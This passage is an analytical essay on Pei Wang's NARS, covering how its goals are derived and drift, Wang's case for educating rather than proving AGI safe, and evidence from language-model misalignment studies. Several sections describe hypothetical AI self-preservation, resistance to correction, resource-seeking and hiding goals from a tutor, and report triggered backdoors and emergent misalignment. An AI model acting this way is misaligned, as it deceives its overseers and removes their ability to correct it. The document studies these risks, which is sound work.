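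Wang is right that a low score on one task does not refute his theory. By the same reasoning, supporters cannot cite NARS's win at Frozen Lake as evidence for it while dismissing its loss at Taxi. NARS still has to be tested, because the theory predicts how a system should behave when its task changes or its resources run short.

To test those predictions, the developers could hand over a finished version of NARS. Outsiders would then choose a series of tasks the developers had not seen and encode the input the same way for NARS and its competitors. Each program would go through the whole series with one memory and one set of settings. The score would measure how much a program improves for a given amount of experience, rather than how well it performs at the end.

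The outsiders could also halve the time for each decision or reduce the memory. Wang claims that a system designed for scarce resources will cope with such changes and that a system designed for ample resources cannot be patched to do so. If NARS got gradually worse while its competitors stopped working, that would be good evidence for his approach, even if its scores were low throughout. If an ordinary learning program with time and memory limits coped just as well, his main argument for starting from scarcity would be much weaker.

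## How goals arise, compete and drift

In most of the tests so far, a person gave the program one goal, such as hitting a ball or avoiding a crash. A general-purpose system would have many goals at once and would have formed most of them itself.

In his 2010 specification, Wang defines a goal as a sentence containing an event that the system tries to bring about through its operations. Nothing NARS learns is completely certain, so achieving a goal means making the event as close to completely true as possible.

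In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes original goals, which come from outside the system, from derived goals, which the system forms from another goal and a belief. In animals, he counts innate drives as original and all other motives as derived. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, explain that each new copy of NARS starts without goals and receives its first ones while it runs. It cannot choose or refuse them. Wang calls intelligence morally neutral because what a system values depends on its original goals and its experience.

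### From one goal to the next

NARS derives new goals the same way it derives new questions, by using its rules backward. If it has goal A and believes that B leads to A, it can form goal B. For example, a household robot that has the goal of keeping the floor clean and believes that vacuuming cleans floors forms the goal of vacuuming. If it also believes that it needs a charged battery to vacuum, it forms the goal of charging the battery.

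NARS can derive a goal from a weak belief. Some of its beliefs come from induction, abduction or analogy, and a goal derived from one of these is only an educated guess. In an example from Hahm and colleagues, NARS has the single goal of touching a finish line and some background knowledge, including that it can jump over things. When it meets an obstacle, it forms the goal of jumping over it, does so, and continues toward the line.

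### Why NARS does not act at once

NARS first treats a derived goal as evidence about whether an event is desirable. If it acted on every derived goal immediately, it might realize too late that it had ruined something more important.

Each event E can have a desire value, which is the truth value of the statement

E ⇒ D

where D is the system's desired state. D is not a sentence in memory. It is a device that Wang uses in designing the system, and it stands for a summary of all the current goals. The definition lets NARS calculate with desires using the functions it already has for beliefs.

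A derived goal then goes through these steps:

1. The backward rule gives the event a desire value, based on the parent goal and the belief.
2. The revision rule pools this value with what other goals have contributed about the same event.
3. A decision rule checks whether the event is now desirable enough to pursue.
4. If it is, the system checks whether the event has already happened. If not, it executes the event if that is one of its own operations, and otherwise derives further goals from it.

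The decision rule in the specification is

p × (d − 0.5) + 0.5 > t

where d is the expected desirability of the event, p is the expected plausibility that the system can achieve it, and t is a threshold above 0.5. (The specification attaches d and p to the opposite quantities, apparently by mistake, since its own explanation of the formula requires this reading.) Hahm and colleagues use a simpler rule that compares only the desirability with a threshold.

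### Two goals and one vacuum cleaner

Suppose the robot's goal of a clean floor has a desire value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and its belief that vacuuming leads to a clean floor has a truth value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩. The deduction function gives vacuuming a desire value of ⟨1, 0.81⟩, so d is 0.905. If p is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.6, the decision rule gives 0.88 and the robot starts vacuuming. If the battery were nearly flat and p were 0.2, the rule would give only 0.58 and the robot would not start.

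Now suppose a baby is asleep in the next room. The robot has a desire value of ⟨0, 0.9⟩ for the baby waking up, and its belief that vacuuming will wake the baby has a truth value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩. This should count against vacuuming, but a deduction from a premise with a frequency of 0 has a confidence of 0, so the robot vacuums anyway.

The robot can get around this by using negation the same way NARS does to conclude that robins are not fish. It represents its second goal as the statement that a waking baby leads to the opposite of the desired state, with a frequency of 1. By deduction, vacuuming also leads to that opposite, with a truth value of ⟨1, 0.81⟩. This is equivalent to a desire value of ⟨0, 0.81⟩ for vacuuming, which revision can combine with the evidence from the first goal.

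| Goals considered | Desire value of vacuuming | Decision rule | Does the robot vacuum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor only | ⟨1, 0.81⟩ | 0.88 | Yes |
| Clean floor and sleeping baby | ⟨0.5, 0.90⟩ | 0.50 | No |
| The same, but with a confidence of only 0.5 for the second goal | ⟨0.84, 0.84⟩ | 0.77 | Yes |

In *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, Wang describes the behavior in the second row. He writes that the system will not use an event to achieve a goal if the event also has a highly undesired consequence. The deduction function alone doesn't produce this result.

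In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Xu points out that this workaround also has a gap, since D exists only as a design device and the logic doesn't yet define its opposite. Xu adds that Wang's 2013 book does not specify desire functions for particular rules. Some earlier work on NARS used a different deduction function, one that calculates confidence without the frequencies. This function gives vacuuming the right value of ⟨0, 0.81⟩ directly, but it doesn't distinguish harmful actions from useless ones. If the robot has learned that singing a lullaby does not clean the floor, the goal of a clean floor becomes as strong a reason not to sing as if singing made the floor dirty.

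### Avoiding an event

NARS researchers have often represented "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". In another example from Hahm and colleagues, a car controlled by NARS has the goals of driving forward and not hitting pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears in the road, the second goal leads the system to form the goals of braking and not driving.

This works because braking actually prevents the collision. Xu shows how the same notation can go wrong. Suppose pressing a button is followed by no injury 90 percent of the time, but by an injury 70 percent of the time when a warning light is on. A system with the goal "not hurt" can treat pressing the button as a way to avoid injury, although doing nothing would be just as safe. Because 90 is more than 70, it may press the button even when the light is on.

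Xu proposes a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for an event the system should avoid. Anything likely to cause the event also becomes an anti-goal, but an action gets no support just because the event tends not to follow it. A further operation connects anti-goals with ordinary goals when the system has to act to prevent something, as the car does by braking. Xu has checked the rules on four minimal cases, so how they work in a system with many goals is still unknown.

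### What the numbers leave out

Decision theory usually multiplies the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer reject decision theory and reinforcement learning as models for AGI because both assume knowledge and resources that such a system won't have. *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, part of Wang's course notes, specifies that NARS is not given probability or utility functions.

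But desire values handle rare disasters poorly. Suppose vacuuming has a 1 percent chance of starting a fire, and the robot is almost certain that a fire is undesirable. The deduction function gives this danger a confidence of about 0.009, so it has almost no effect on the decision. The function from earlier work instead gives a fire with a 1 percent chance the same weight as a certain one, so the robot might never vacuum. A designer could make "a risk of fire" an undesired event in its own right, but would have to anticipate each such risk or rely on the system to learn it.

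Another problem is that support from different goals adds up. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, agrees that such goals are likely to arise, but argues that a system need not pursue them at all costs because it has other goals to consider. His solution is to keep these goals from becoming dominant rather than prevent them from forming.

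The revision rule combines the desire values that a derived goal receives from different goals. If ten goals each give "acquire more resources" a desire value of ⟨1, 0.81⟩ based on separate evidence, and one equally strong goal opposes it, the combined frequency is 0.91. A derived goal that is useful for almost everything will therefore tend to dominate unless the system has about as many reasons against it.

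### How a derived goal becomes independent

Once NARS has derived a goal, that goal competes for processing time independently of the goal it came from. Wang contrasts this with a subroutine in an ordinary program, which ends when the routine that called it ends. A NARS robot that started charging its battery so that it could clean could go on charging after its owner had told it to stop cleaning.

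Wang calls it goal alienation when a derived goal becomes an end in itself and has little to do with its parent goal, or even prevents the system from achieving the parent goal. He gives several reasons for designing NARS to allow this.

In NARS, a derived goal can outlast its parent goal, partly because a system with limited resources can't remember how it derived every goal and reconsider the whole history at each step. The derived goal may also still be useful. For a cleaning robot, a charged battery helps with many tasks, and the owner may ask for a clean floor again tomorrow. The system has no sure way to tell from the state of the original goals whether a derived goal still has value.

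The belief used to derive one goal from another may also be wrong. A robot that rearranges the furniture to make vacuuming easier might block the only way to its charging dock. Even if each derivation is reasonable, the result can defeat the original purpose.

Wang traces the idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the "functional autonomy" of human motives. Someone may take up running to lose weight and still run years after reaching their target weight. Wang extends this to all intelligent systems. He thinks it explains why people enjoy art, music and games, which usually began as means to other ends, and why many of the best scientists, artists and athletes pursue their work for its own sake. In his view, the motives that distinguish humans from other animals are the ones that have moved furthest from their biological roots.

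This is plausible for the runner, but less so for play and music. Young animals don't derive play from another goal, which suggests that it is an innate drive and so, by Wang's definition, an original goal. An activity may have helped our ancestors survive, but that concerns evolution, which Wang distinguishes from adaptation within one lifetime. To support his claim, he needs cases where a person first pursued an activity as a means and later came to value it for itself.

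The examples from Hahm and colleagues don't demonstrate alienation either, because jumping and braking both serve the goals they came from. A simple experiment would be to give NARS a goal, wait until it has derived others, withdraw the original, and measure how long the derived goals still affect its behavior.

### Is alienation unavoidable?

Wang says that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, and that banning it would mean banning intelligence. Whether this is true depends on which change in goals he means by the term.

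If he means that derived goals change, he is right, but the claim is weak, because any system that learns will revise its plans. A navigation program that finds a road closed drops the goal of reaching that road but keeps its destination. A system with imperfect beliefs will also sometimes adopt a derived goal that works against its parent goal, and no design can rule this out.

Original goals in NARS can lose their influence. An original goal competes with derived goals under the same rules, its priority falls over time, and the system may eventually forget it. Hahm and colleagues expect that over a very long lifetime, NARS may no longer desire the goals it began with.

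But they also mention a remedy in a footnote, which is to enter the goals again periodically. If each entry counts as new evidence, this would raise both the goal's priority and the confidence of its desire value. The owner would then find it harder to change the goal, but the remedy shows that whether the original goals lose influence depends on how people design and use the system. Wang's argument about limited resources doesn't rule this out, because remembering ten original goals takes few resources, even though remembering how 100,000 derived goals arose may take too many.

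Wang argues that deriving only goals the system can prove consistent with its original ones would prevent alienation, but would produce a conventional computer without intelligence. However, a system could check its most influential goals from time to time and drop those that no longer seem to help. Such checks would sometimes fail, but they would limit the drift, and they require no more certainty than any other inference in NARS. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for another middle course, in which higher-level goals stabilize a system's goals or moderate how they change.

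The strongest claim is that the system rewrites its original goals. Deriving a goal adds a new sentence and leaves the old one unchanged, but the desire value of the original event can change as other goals contribute evidence. The specification also suggests that a system that monitors itself may deliberately change a desire value. A designer could leave out that ability or prevent the system from using it on original goals.

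Keeping the meaning of a goal fixed is harder. In NARS, the meaning of a term depends on experience, so "keep people safe" may come to require different things as the system learns more about people and safety. A goal written in Narsese has an exact form, but what counts as achieving it can still be unclear to the system. This answers a commenter on *[link] Pei Wang*, a LessWrong post about the 2012 paper, who argued that if an agent's goals are formally definable, any vagueness lies in our descriptions and not in the agent. Some change of this kind seems unavoidable in a system that learns what its words mean, but it need not be for the worse. A child who learns that words can hurt still has the goal of being kind and understands it better.

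### Instrumental and final goals

One objection to Wang's argument is that he does not clearly distinguish instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for what they lead to, from final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. If only instrumental goals change, the agent is adapting its methods, and nothing that matters has drifted.

Wang's distinction between original and derived goals differs from the one between final and instrumental goals because it concerns where a goal came from rather than why the system pursues it now. "Fetch the ladder" is an original goal for the robot if its owner types it in, even though the owner wants the ladder only to change a light bulb. If the robot keeps charging its battery when no other goal requires it, charging is a derived goal that the robot treats as final.

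NARS has no separate category for final goals. It defines an event's desire value as the extent to which the event leads to D, and D only summarizes the current goals. Wang could therefore reply that the objection assumes a structure his system doesn't have. That is true of NARS, but it doesn't show that other intelligent systems must lack this structure. A designer could mark the original goals as final and have the system keep other goals only while they serve the original ones.

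Hahm and colleagues note that NARS keeps a limited record of where a derived goal came from. When someone withdraws an original goal, the system could use that record to find goals that depended on it and reconsider them. It could not subtract the original goal's contribution, because after revision it has no record of how much each source contributed, and some of the record of sources may also be missing.

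## Education instead of proof

If a machine's goals change with its experience, giving it good goals at the start does not determine how it will behave later. Wang concludes that people will have to make such machines safe mainly by educating them, and that nobody can prove beforehand that the education will succeed. He defends this view in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, and in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety.

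### Wang's argument

Wang's reasoning has six steps:

1. An intelligent system adapts to its environment.
2. The goals of an adaptive system depend on its experience as well as its design.
3. Its knowledge and resources are always insufficient, so it may do harm through ignorance even if its goals are good.
4. A proof establishes something about a formal model, and the world may differ from the model.
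5. Therefore, nobody can guarantee beforehand that an intelligent system will be safe.
6. The part of the design that makes the system intelligent favors no particular goals, so the main way to make the system safer is to control its experience.

The first two premises come from Wang's definition of intelligence and from how NARS derives goals. The third would hold even if goals never changed. For example, a robot nurse whose only goal is to help might give a patient penicillin because nobody had told it about her allergy.

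The fourth premise is Wang's claim that statements about how a machine will behave in the world are empirical, so they can have strong evidence behind them but never a proof. For example, a programmer who proves that a delivery robot will never hit anyone has to assume something about how people move, and a child on a skateboard may not move that way. Davey (2016) reports in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* that the AI researcher Bas Steunebrink takes a similar view. He says that designers cannot fully describe the real environment or foresee where the machine will end up, and that a proof about a controlled environment may not apply elsewhere.

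Wang doesn't think education can guarantee safety either. No tutor can fully control what a complicated system experiences. Even a well-taught system may derive goals that conflict with what it was taught, or take actions whose effects surprise it. Wang compares its developers to parents, who raise a friendly child by teaching rather than bioengineering but should still be ready for unexpected events.

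### What education means for a machine

Wang defines education as a special kind of socialization, in which a tutor gives a system a predetermined part of its experience to produce certain goals, beliefs and actions. It is one of five things that shape how a copy of NARS behaves:

| What shapes behavior | What it contains | Does it change later? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic core | The logic and the control mechanism | No |
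| Executable operations | Sensors, motors and software tools | Rarely, except that tools come and go |
| Initial memory | Beliefs and goals loaded at the start, or nothing | Yes |
| Education time | Experience that a tutor selects or provides | Yes |
| Exploration time | Unrestricted experience | Yes |

The tutor can be a person or another computer, and education can alternate with exploration. Developers could load the initial memory with goals and beliefs in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, along with many more detailed rules. The system could later revise all of them.

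Loading many facts isn't enough, because the system also has to learn which beliefs matter and when. A robot might store the belief that steam burns people, with high confidence, but never use it while pouring tea. Lessons about hot drinks would raise the priority of that belief and connect it with the relevant questions and goals. Unlike human teachers, however, developers can copy a well-educated system's memory into other machines, which then don't need the lessons.

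In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett describe nine methods such a tutor could use, including demonstration, simplified tasks and extra rewards for good moves. They name NARS among the systems meant to start with little knowledge and learn to behave well. Their experiments instead use Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error method, on a small maze and a sliding puzzle, where several of the tutoring methods greatly reduced the number of training steps. These results show that tutoring can speed up the learning of skills, but not that it can teach values. The researchers also warn that extra rewards can mislead. For example, a chess player who gets points for captures may pass up a winning move to capture more pieces.

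Later experience can also outweigh what a tutor teaches. Suppose a robot has nine separate lessons showing that people get annoyed when it moves their papers. With the usual settings, its belief has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. After its release, it moves papers 91 times while the owners are out and sees no annoyance. The frequency is now 0.09 and the confidence 0.99. The robot has summarized its evidence correctly, but it no longer expects people to be annoyed.

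Minai (2025) warns in *Bounded Alignment* that any machine that keeps learning could lose its "factory settings" for good behavior over a long life. Wang's answer is to keep educating the system, which helps as long as the tutor can still reach it and notices what it has unlearned.

### The exchange with Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser opened the exchange on April 7, 2012, with a list of statements that Wang had already accepted, depending on what "AGI" means. One was that AGI is likely this century, and another was that it might threaten human existence or be the best thing that ever happens to us. Muehlhauser thought these statements supported a policy that he and his colleague Anna Salamon had recommended, which was to speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities so that the first superhuman AGI is safe.

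Wang rejected the policy of slowing research. He thought it rested on speculation about a kind of AGI that nobody will ever build, and that only actual research can reveal which kind is possible. He wrote that banning research because of imaginary risks harms humanity as much as risky research does. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would say the same about making a laboratory strain of bird flu more deadly. Wang did not address the comparison, but replied that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down, although people were free to promote their own line of research.

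Muehlhauser also denied that his case depended on one kind of AGI. He had defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and a system with limited knowledge and resources can have that capacity. Wang answered that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems like AIXI, the idealized agent with unlimited computing power, and do not apply to NARS. But Wang also says that any goal can be implanted in NARS, so the worry that a capable machine might pursue harmful goals still applies to it.

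Muehlhauser favored designing a machine's goals through "Friendly AI", an approach associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version he found most promising, a machine would learn human values and work out what we would want if we knew more and were more the people we wish we were. He conceded that this looked impossible at the time, but thought it might be the only way to secure a good future.

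Wang raised three difficulties. Goals built into an adaptive system do not fully determine the goals it later pursues. People rarely agree on anything, so it is unclear who would write the specification. A system with perfect goals could still cause damage in a situation it did not understand.

The second of these difficulties also applies to education. A tutor has to decide what to teach, and two tutors may disagree about when a white lie is acceptable. A smaller advantage of education is that a tutor can teach by example without first writing out a complete set of values.

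Muehlhauser thought that much safety research could begin before anyone knew how to build an AGI. Philosophers could study what humans want, for instance, and AI researchers could develop ways to extract people's preferences. Wang thought that understanding how AGIs work had to come first, because a theory of how to educate them depends on it. He expected researchers to learn mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", as parents learn from their children.

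Wang has the better case for questions about a particular design, such as how often a lesson needs repeating. But Muehlhauser's examples concern people, and researchers don't need a working machine to study his own question about who writes the specification.

On April 19, Muehlhauser argued that an AGI would adapt its methods while protecting its final goals. Wang replied the next day that they had made their different beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time.

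### A harmless infancy

Three years later, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), added an argument about timing. They were responding to the hypothesis of a fast takeoff, in which a machine of roughly human ability improves itself within seconds, hours or days and leaves people no time to react. They also set aside human misuse. Their case for education makes three claims:

- *A harmless start.* When someone first switches on an AGI, it lacks experience and has only the knowledge and resources its developers give it. It could not charm its guards or hide how clever it is.
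- *Visible growth.* Developers should easily notice if it begins to improve itself radically, acquire resources or learn harmful skills, such as those of warfare.
- *Room to intervene.* No forecast has a machine going from harmless to a threat to humanity in one step, so developers can let it grow only as far as they are comfortable with.

The first claim is plausible for a system like NARS, which begins with few skills, but it doesn't hold for every machine. Wang says developers can copy an educated memory into a new machine, which then has no infancy. The claim also applies only until the system can learn quickly by itself. Bieger and colleagues observe that a machine that learns to read and gains internet access could acquire vast amounts of knowledge if its hardware and software allow it.

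One advantage of NARS is that developers can see some of its growth, for example by searching its memory for a goal such as acquiring more computers. This search is difficult because the meanings of the system's terms shift with experience. "Keep the owner informed" might look harmless but be harmful, depending on what the system now counts as informing. Nobody could check every goal this way if the system had derived 100,000 of them.

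The third claim depends on people as much as on machines, because someone has to watch the system, recognize a warning and be willing to stop a project that is going well. The phrase "as far as we are comfortable" sets no threshold for stopping, and the developers most eager to continue may be the most comfortable.

Bieger and colleagues also doubt that a grown AGI would attack people. A machine with limited resources and many goals might never conclude that people are a threat, or might see them as partners. It would know that it makes mistakes, that a failed attack could destroy it, and that more powerful machines might exist. These are reasons for the machine to be cautious, but it might just wait until it was strong enough. The paper also suggests that a machine is unlikely to consider using skills it lacks and has never practiced. That fits poorly with the purpose of AGI, which is to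 handle situations its teachers did not foresee.

### How much a proof can cover

Nobody can prove that a robot will never do harm in an open world, so Wang's fourth premise is sound. But it supports a more limited conclusion than "education instead of proof" suggests, because engineers often prove narrower claims. In NARS, a command to move an arm passes through a channel of ordinary code. A programmer could prove that this code never commands the motor to exceed a certain force, whatever the reasoning system's beliefs and goals. The proof assumes that the processor and motor work as described, but it doesn't require predicting the robot's experience.

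Such a limit removes some accidents that lessons could only make less likely, and it stays in place when the robot learns something new. It doesn't make the robot safe, because a weak arm can still turn on a gas tap. Wang says that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources would turn it into an ordinary computer without intelligence, but this describes a system in which everything is fixed. A designer can fix a few things and let the rest adapt.

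The sixth step also needs a qualification. Wang's view that intelligence is morally neutral has unexpected support from Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong defends a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He argues for it even for agents that have no explicit function to maximize, such as neural networks and humans. He draws the practical lesson that designers have to work carefully to give a machine the goals they value, because intelligence won't supply them.

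The design of NARS affects how dangerous it can be, even though its core favors no goals. NARS tends to neglect rare disasters, such as a 1 percent chance of starting a fire, and a better rule for handling them would help in cases that no tutor anticipated. Safety also depends on the threshold at which a goal leads to action and on the operations the system can perform, which Wang counts as part of what a designer provides. The summary of the chapter on education in *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls education the key to safety because the design is "content-independent". That is a reason to expect the system's values to come from education, but much of its safety depends on the design.

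### Would a machine protect its goals?

Muehlhauser's strongest objection to the second premise came from Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. A robot whose only final goal is a clean floor can predict that the floor will get dirty if someone reprograms it to care about the garden, so it has a reason to resist. Muehlhauser inferred that an advanced AGI would change its methods as it learned but keep its final goals.

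This would be good if the original goals were right, because they would not drift. If they were slightly wrong, the machine would have the same reason to resist correction, whether by reprogramming or by teaching.

Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to protect their goals assumes that an agent has a final goal, can predict how its goals might change, and judges those changes by its current goals. NARS has no separate category of final goals, and its original goals can lose influence without any decision on its part. Even an agent with a reason to protect its goals may be unable to do so, just as a person who wants to stay enthusiastic about the violin may lose interest anyway.

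Still, something like goal protection could arise in NARS through its ordinary rules. Suppose the robot has the goal of a clean floor and believes that the floor will be clean if the robot keeps wanting it to be, and the goal and the belief each have a value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩. Working backward, the robot derives the goal of continuing to want a clean floor, with a desire value of ⟨1, 0.81⟩. This requires beliefs about its own goals, and therefore the self-monitoring layer that ONA lacks.

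A system with ten goals would derive ten such goals, each protecting one of the original ten, and these might compete. But the original goals also all support a single event, "nobody changes my goals", and their support adds up, just as it does for acquiring resources. A mature NARS might therefore drift from its original goals and also object when its owner tries to restore them. Wang can reply that the tutor could teach the system to value correction before it has any beliefs about its own goals. This is a reasonable plan, but that value is as open to revision as everything else the system learns.

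### What children bring with them

*Raising AI* notes that human infants tend to imitate the people around them. Infants are also born with hunger, fear and a need for company, which make teaching possible. A new copy of NARS has no goals until someone supplies them. One reader of Wang's dialogue with Muehlhauser complained that a machine would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that restrain most people, and added that we are bad at educating children even with those restraints.

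Small differences between human brains may change how upbringing affects a person. Some people grow up in caring homes and show little concern for others, although they share nearly all their biology with their siblings. A computer program differs from a child far more than these siblings differ from each other, so education may not affect it the way it affects a child.

Defenders of education have several replies. One reader pointed out that most children grow up to be average people and very few become tyrants. Developers can also control a machine's upbringing far more closely than any parent can control a child's. They can restore the machine's memory to an earlier state after a bad lesson, or raise twenty copies in different ways and keep the best. NARS also would not inherit jealousy or a taste for revenge.

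The reply about average people is the weakest, because it relies on the inherited drives that the machine lacks. A third reader responded by asking how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The point about control is stronger, especially early on. Minai argues that any generally intelligent agent needs its own drives, beginning with self-preservation, so it may be impossible to leave out the bad ones. Wang would disagree, because NARS can work on whatever goals it receives.

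Developers could also supply the missing social drives. Bieger and colleagues mention the AI researcher Mark Waser, who proposed a drive toward cooperation and community. But if lessons work only in a machine with such a drive, the designer must do an important part of the work before teaching begins. Wang allows for this, since he says that initial goals matter. Education and design would then both be necessary, so the comparison with children would support his emphasis on education less than it seems to.

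### Has the pupil learned?

A tutor sees what a pupil does, but different beliefs can produce the same behavior. A robot that leaves the vases alone in every lesson may have learned not to touch them, or not to touch them while somebody is in the room. If a tutor was always present, each lesson is positive evidence for both beliefs, and the robot has no reason to prefer the one the tutor intended. The robot is not deceiving anyone. The tutor can resolve the ambiguity by leaving the room and watching through a camera, but only if she has thought of the difference.

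A more capable pupil might deliberately mislead its tutor. If a NARS system has a goal its tutor would reject, and believes that revealing the goal would lead the tutor to remove it, the system can derive a second goal of hiding the first. It would then behave well for as long as that seemed useful. This needs no special motive, because the system derives the goal of charging its battery in the same way.

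The best reply combines two ideas from *Safe Baby AGI*: developers should study a machine's goals while it is still simple, because a beginner cannot keep up such a pretense, and they should let it grow slowly enough to notice when a goal appears that nobody taught. Steunebrink similarly proposes a teaching plan with tests after each stage, which developers would use to decide whether to continue, teach the material again or rework the design. In his approach, the machine makes only small, reversible changes to itself and keeps those that experience supports.

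This makes deception harder and lets the tutor backtrack. But the tests must be good enough at every stage, including the first stage at which the pupil understands what a test is. NARS might let its developers compare its behavior with its stored goals, which would be an advantage over testing behavior alone. No published work on NARS reports trying this with a system that had a reason to conceal anything.

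### A reason not to build?

The reader who doubted our skill with children accepted Wang's conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety, but used it to argue against him. If an AGI is like a child whose future is far more uncertain, creating one sounds irresponsible. On this view, Wang refutes the proposal to fund safety research but does not answer the proposal to stop funding capabilities research.

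Wang responds in his online book by comparing AI with other technologies, which are neither safe in every circumstance nor bound to do harm. He says that an intelligent species does not deal with uncertainty by giving up a whole line of research. He is right that a missing guarantee cannot be decisive by itself, since we build airplanes and have children without one.

But we accept those risks because we have some idea how large they are and how far the damage can spread. Airlines have records of many flights, and one badly raised person can usually do only limited harm. A badly educated machine could pass its memory to thousands of copies. Wang argues that the risks of AGI are too speculative to justify slowing down, yet he also says that the conduct of such machines is hard to predict, which weakens the grounds for calling the risk small.

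Minai accepts the same uncertainty. He holds that complete alignment with human values and wishes is impossible even in principle, and that we should instead ask for behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we do with well-behaved people and trained animals. This standard is sensible for a robot waiter, but it might be too low for a machine whose actions have much wider effects.

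The risk from an AI system depends on how capable it is. A program that learns to play Pong poses no threat, so stopping work on it would protect nobody. This supports Wang's wish to continue with small systems and learn from them. It also means his position needs a point at which researchers would stop and a way to tell that they have reached it, and he provides neither.

### Evidence from trained language models

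Wang had no educated AGI to study, and there is still no NARS whose upbringing could test his claims. Large language models offer evidence, but it is indirect because they are not NARS and have no list of beliefs with a truth value attached to each. Developers shape a model's conduct by choosing what it learns from, and researchers can measure the results.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks, each with a response that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0 percent before the training. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans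 and a suggestion that a woman who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50 percent.

The control experiments are especially relevant to education. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples appear to express. It also appeared in models without the usual training to be helpful and harmless, and stopping the training early was not a simple fix.

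The findings support Wang's premise that experience shapes conduct, but they also give tutors reason to doubt that they know what a lesson teaches. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. It also reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

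In another experiment, Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Anyone who tested such a model without the trigger would have concluded that its education had gone well.

NARS might be less prone to such spillover because a lesson affects other beliefs through shared terms. A developer could also trace part of that effect using the record of inputs attached to each belief. But NARS might also be worse in ways nobody has seen. Someone could test this by teaching ONA a narrow bad habit and checking its behavior on unrelated tasks.

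Developers of language models have meanwhile begun to look for safety assurances that fall short of proof but offer more than hope that training went well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures kill people. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

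Some of the proposed measures resemble advice to a tutor. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, track whether it recognizes that it is being tested, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. Other measures, such as stronger barriers around the test environment and a monitor that automatically pauses the run, don't depend on what the model has learned.

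Wang could accept safety cases without giving up any of his premises, since he allows that strong evidence can support claims about a machine's conduct. But safety cases do counter his suggestion that little can be settled before the machine exists and has begun to learn. In a safety case for a NARS robot, a developer could write down beforehand which limits in the code she has proved, what she will teach, which tests the robot must pass with nobody in the room, and what result would make her stop. She would then have to defend the case to people who had not built the robot.

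OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or by the public. In Wang's terms, they cover education time. Exploration time, when the system keeps learning from experience that nobody has chosen for it, is the harder case.

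## Why the project has moved slowly

Wang had written down most of the ideas behind NARS by 1986. Forty years later, the logic is fully specified and several programs implement large parts of it. But only a handful of people do most of the work, and the control mechanism is still unsettled.

### From Beijing to Philadelphia

Wang became interested in AI in the early 1980s as an undergraduate at Peking University. He recalls in the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis that nobody in his department worked on or taught the subject, so he read what he could find and discussed his ideas with friends. He finished the first version of his system as a graduate student. His 1986 master's thesis already contained almost all the ideas in his doctoral thesis, in less detail.

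The university then hired Wang as a lecturer. That summer, a classmate persuaded him to help with the Chinese translation of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Wang found many of his own ideas in the book and wrote to Hofstadter. They exchanged papers and noticed how much their research overlapped. Hofstadter arranged for Wang to join his group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition at Indiana University. He became Wang's main adviser, although he did not share all of Wang's opinions about intelligence.

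The posts in the table come from Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* at Temple University.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1986 | Wang becomes a lecturer at Peking University |
| May 1991 | He joins Hofstadter's group |
| August 1995 | He submits his doctoral thesis, which describes NARS 3.0 |
| April 1998 | He joins the company Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind, as a software engineer |
| July 1998 | He puts a demonstration of NARS on the web |
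| January 2000 | He becomes Webmind's director of research |
| July 2000 | He presents NARS 4.1 at a national AI conference in Austin, Texas |
| July 2001 | He moves to Temple University, three months after leaving Webmind |
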